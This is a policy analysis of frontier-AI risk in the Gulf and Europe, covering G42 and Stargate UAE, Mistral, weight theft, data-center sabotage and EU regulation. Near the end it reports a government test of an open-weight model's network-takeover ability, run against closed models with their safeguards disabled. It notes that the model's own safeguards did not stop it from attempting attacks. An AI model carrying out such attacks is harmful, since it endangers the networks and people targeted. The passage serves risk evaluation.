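American experts have long worried about training frontier models in the Gulf. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that model weights would be significantly harder to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz said it would be much easier for China to steal them, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also lists the risks of sabotage, covert access and foreign courts that could order a company to hand over data.

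These warnings are mainly about American models. If an Emirati developer replaced an American one, its model might be less worth stealing because it would probably be further from the frontier. A thief would gain nothing from taking K2 Horizon, because anyone can download it. The risk of theft would rise if G42 trained a model close to the frontier and kept it private.

Physical attack is a different kind of danger. In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, Marks recounts an earlier warning from Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis that drones made the Gulf an unsafe place for important data centers. Destroying chips slows AI development, so it doesn't make a dangerous model more likely. But Brookings points out that the United States might take on new military commitments to protect the sites, which could draw it further into a regional war.

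Rivals might also attack a data center to stop its owner from training a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. A Gulf state with a frontier model would be an easier target than the United States, since Iran has already shown that it can hit data centers in the Gulf.

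### Europe: another competitor, but under law

Leicht reports in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates have mostly been reluctant to support European computing and frontier models because they fear another competitor in the AI race. More competitors could increase the pressure to cut corners. Hendrycks and his coauthors warn that the spread of AI skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

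Leicht thinks fear of another competitor is a bad reason to oppose European AI. He suggests that a stronger Europe might eventually become a third power that could influence how AI develops. Forethought, a research organization, worries about too much power in one country and describes an extreme case in which American superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, leaves the United States producing 99% of the world's output. It directs its advice to liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain and Japan. A powerful lab in Abu Dhabi would spread control over AI without making it more accountable.

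Mistral is currently several months behind the frontier, so there is little reason to fear that it would speed up American labs, which are already racing each other and China. There is also little reason to hope that it would influence them.

Even a European developer that stayed behind could lower a more immediate risk, that of losing access to American models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on such models to find security flaws, another shutdown could leave them exposed.

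Mistral's models would be a useful backup because customers can run them on their own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, since attackers still get in mainly through basic security failings. They also doubt that most countries could keep up with the leading labs, whose costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, but a backup for defenders doesn't have to match the best model.

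The strongest safety argument for a European frontier developer is that European law could govern how it builds its models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that a country with no frontier developer can't regulate a model while someone is making it. Such a country can only set conditions for using or selling the model there. If Mistral reached the frontier, European officials would have authority over a leading developer at home.

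Leicht approves of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice but doubts that the EU would enforce it once it became a real burden. An American company could ask Washington to intervene, but Mistral couldn't count on the same help, so the law might constrain it more than its American rivals.

However, Mistral also has a powerful backer in the French state, which is its shareholder, lender and customer. In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in pushing for self-regulation of the most general models instead of binding rules. If Mistral were struggling in a bust, the French government would have even more reason to ask for leniency.

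In Europe, a shift toward state-backed developers could not plausibly lower risk by easing commercial pressure. Mistral has private owners and a loan to repay, so it would need revenue more urgently in a bust than it does now.

### Hypothetical scenario: OpenAI cuts its use of Stargate UAE

In this scenario, OpenAI runs short of money and gives up most of its capacity at Stargate UAE. G42 then asks to use the chips for its own models.

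OpenAI has backed out of overseas projects before. It paused its Stargate project in Britain while reining in spending (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). It also failed to reach an agreement for a site in Narvik, Norway, where Microsoft rented 30,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips instead (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI*, 2026). Google took the London data center (The Decoder, *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*).

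In both cases another American company wanted the space, but those deals took place during a boom. G42 would have a better chance of getting the chips if Microsoft and Google had idle data centers of their own.

OpenAI also has new reasons to stay in Abu Dhabi. In November 2026 it signed a five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to bring its models to government, businesses and schools, Stanciuc reports. A pilot already helps officials check whether food import applications follow the rules, using chips inside the UAE. But services like these might need only a small part of the site, so OpenAI could keep them running and give up the rest.

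Even with the chips available, several other things would have to be true for risk to rise.

| Condition | What is known |
|---|---|
| Washington lets G42 train large models | Its current approval for chips ends in April 2027, and the campus is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved providers |
| G42 can build a strong model | It helped build Jais 2, but Abu Dhabi's best model comes from the AI university and is about a year behind on some science tests |
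| The model is dangerous in a way that existing ones aren't | No Gulf developer is known to have tested for this |
| No outsider can stop its use | G42 promised yearly outside reviews, but it is unclear whether any have taken place |

G42 would have enough compute to train powerful models. If the first phase of Stargate UAE has the 253,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects, G42 could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is about 40 times the estimated training compute of Mistral Large 4 and 80 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even if its researchers wasted most of that capacity, G42 could no longer assume that its models were too weak to be dangerous.

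The shift would raise risk only if it were also more dangerous than OpenAI staying. OpenAI's departure would leave a leading lab with less compute and remove some valuable weights from a war zone. The world would probably be slightly safer if G42 then used the chips to run ordinary models for businesses, but the danger would be greater if it trained a powerful private model for the state, because outsiders might not know the model existed.

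The second outcome seems less likely, because it requires American permission and more expertise than G42 has shown. It would be easier before G42's chip approval expires. A large training run by G42 with no published safety tests would be the most useful early warning.

### Hypothetical scenario: Mistral becomes Europe's best-funded independent lab

In this scenario, Mistral comes through a bust with more money than any other independent AI lab in Europe, a group that excludes Google DeepMind because Alphabet owns it. Mistral may already hold this position, given the size of its September round, so the important change would be in its models. With rivals short of cash, Mistral hires experienced researchers and closes much of the gap between its models and those at the frontier.

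Risk would rise if Mistral AI released the weights of a model more dangerous than anything people could already download. The company says its goal is sovereign, open-weight AI at the frontier, so it would be reluctant to keep its best model private.

A British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, gives some idea of how dangerous such a release could be. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a simulated corporate network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares Kimi K3 with the best closed models in July 2026.

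| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Software flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so these results don't show what ordinary customers could do with those models. The results are a better guide to what people could do with an equally capable open model, which they could run without those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

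If Mistral's models are as far behind in hacking as they are in coding, they could match those closed models between December 2026 and May 2027. They might take longer, because Large 4 still trails two Chinese open-weight models on a broad cybersecurity index. The developers of those Chinese models could also reach that level first, in which case a comparable release from Mistral would add little danger, because attackers would already have an equally capable free model.

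The risk from Mistral would be greatest if a bust, or pressure from Beijing, led Chinese developers to keep their best models private. Mistral's releases would then determine how capable the best open-weight model was. Mistral would need to test each model with its safeguards removed, and withhold the weights if the tests showed the model was dangerous.

Mistral did part of this with Large 4, when outsiders tested a less restricted version. But no one can recall weights once they are public, so European law would lower the risk only if officials could assess a model in the weeks between its first launch and its open release.

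The source of Mistral's money might matter too. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in the company, and the UAE has committed $35 billion to $59 billion to French data centers, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. If European public money fell short in a bust, Gulf funds could become much larger shareholders. EU law would still apply to Mistral, but investors might ask for privileged access to its unreleased models in return for a rescue.
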